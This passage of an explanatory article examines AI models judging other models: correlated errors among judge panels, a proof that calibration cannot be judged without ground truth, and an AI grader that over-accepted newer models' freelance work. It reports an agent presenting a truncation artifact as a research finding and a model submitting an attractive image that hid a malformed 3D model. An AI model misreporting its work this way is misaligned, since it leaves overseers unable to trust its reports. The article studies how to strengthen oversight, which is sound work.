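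The models were right about 68% of the time on average. A majority vote among them was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. If their errors had been correlated only because some questions are harder than others, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

Kohli expresses this as a number of effective votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

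effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The measured correlation between the nine judges was 0.391, where 0 would mean they were independent, so together they were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when Kohli gave the methods the right answers.

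Unanimous agreement did not guarantee a correct answer. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Some of the 29 may not be real errors, because the test includes many questions on which people disagree. But on a different test, in which the models judged which of two answers was better, their nine votes were worth only 2.0 independent votes.

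*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, also found shared errors. According to Kohli, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. Errors overlapped more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. As models improve, a second model may therefore catch a smaller share of the first one's remaining mistakes.

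Using a different kind of model doesn't always help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, including Jev, which Demir also tested. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when set to reason at length. Some of the apparent errors may have come from disagreement among the human raters, and the data can't separate that from tendencies the models share. But Demir's combination halved the number of wrong citations, so the benefit of a second model depends on the task.

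A model that checks its own work may simply repeat its mistakes. Ahuja found no gain in accuracy when models reread their own answers.

### What a judge can't establish without ground truth

Wang proved that no model can reliably measure another model's calibration unless someone supplies correct answers. The proof compares two possible worlds. Here is an example:

1. A model gives the birthdays of 1,000 strangers and says it is 100% confident in each.
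2. In one world, every birthday is right, so the model's calibration error is 0. In the other, every birthday is wrong, so the error is 1.
3. The questions, answers and stated confidence are the same in both worlds. A judge that sees only these has no way to tell the worlds apart.
4. The judge must therefore give the same estimate, *v*, in both. It is off by *v* in the first world and by 1 − *v* in the second. These add up to 1, so the judge is off by at least 0.5 in one of them.

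Adding judges or computing time doesn't help, because the extra judges would also receive the same information in both worlds. Asking the first model for more answers doesn't help either, since it would give the same ones.

Wang applies the result to any judge that sees only questions and answers, however capable, but this is too broad for some tasks. The proof works only if the truth could be different while the question and answer stay the same. That is possible for a stranger's birthday or a borrower's future payments, but 17 × 23 is always 391, so a judge that can multiply can work out the ground truth. Likewise, a judge that can read the filing can check whether the memo copied the debt figure correctly.

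The theorem also describes a worst case, and real models are rarely that misleading. In Wang's tests on MMLU, answers given with more confidence were more often right. For the three models, the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.95 (1 would mean a perfect match in order). A reviewer could use a model's confidence to decide which answers to read first.

Confidence was much less informative about the size of a model's calibration error. Wang found no statistically significant relationship between them in most tests. This is weak evidence, because the reported statistics imply that some tests compared only three or four groups of answers.

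### When the judge meets a newer model

An AI judge can rank models correctly and still badly misjudge how good they are. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives an example from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects such as floor plans and animations. People decide whether each AI-made result is at least as good as a professional's.

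The researchers built an AI judge that opens and inspects the files as a client would. They adjusted it until its acceptance rate for four earlier models roughly matched the human rate, then tested it on two newer models. The last column follows from the other two, because the judge can't have accepted more good projects than people found in total.

| Work produced by | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Minimum share of the judge's acceptances that were wrong |
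|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a developer could use it to see whether a new version was better. But a client who relied on it to accept individual projects would have received unacceptable work more than half the time.

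For a bathroom design project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. To notice this serious fault, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software and inspect it, which current agents do poorly.

This judge did not meet premise 4, that a guarantee survives changes to the system. If a lender adjusted a judge to suit one model and then switched to another model, it would need people to grade new samples.

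The judge could still reduce human work as a first filter. If it rarely rejects good work, people could inspect only the 188 of every 1,000 Opus projects that it accepts and find most of the 83 good ones. The Center for AI Safety doesn't report how often the judge rejected good work, so it's uncertain how much work this would save.

A separate critic can also improve work before anyone accepts it. The Center for AI Safety had one agent review each project and another revise it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The center says this improved the results, because agents tend to overrate their own work, but it doesn't report by how much.

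### Evidence from outside the models

Wang's two worlds look the same to the judge only because it has no evidence that would differ between them. A birth register would provide that evidence, as software tests can for code and the filing can for many of the claims in a credit memo.

*JuryProbe* (2026) uses this idea to improve panels of judges. It estimates when judges are likely to share a mistake and sends the claims they accepted in those cases for checking against evidence. Adding more judges that work from memory might just repeat the error.

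Rerunning the work can also reveal mistakes that are not apparent from a convincing report. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with an output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported this as a finding about the models' abilities. A judge that read only the report might have accepted that finding, but repeating the experiment with a higher limit would have exposed the mistake.

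A person can also check a small sample of the judge's decisions. Suppose the judge accepts 9,000 of 10,000 memos, and the analyst finds no errors in a random sample of 90 accepted ones. The lender can then be fairly confident that fewer than 3.3% of the accepted memos are wrong, even if the judge shares many of the writing model's blind spots. Checking the sample takes 22.5 hours and reading all 1,000 rejected memos takes another 250, compared with 2,500 hours to check every memo.

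The sample is necessary because the acceptance rate is a poor measure of how many errors the judge missed. If the analyst finds errors, the lender may have to improve the judge or review more memos.

Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of correct answers that people must supply. A lender that would otherwise need 90 checked memos to measure a model's accuracy would still need at least 45. A more capable judge might reduce the number further, but the lender could also use that model to write the memos.

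Neither tools nor a sample can yet show whether the borrower will keep up its payments. Judges can check whether the memo's reasoning is sound and whether its evidence is in the filing. But if nine of them agree that the borrower will pay, they may all be relying on the same mistaken assumption, and the lender won't know until the loan ends.
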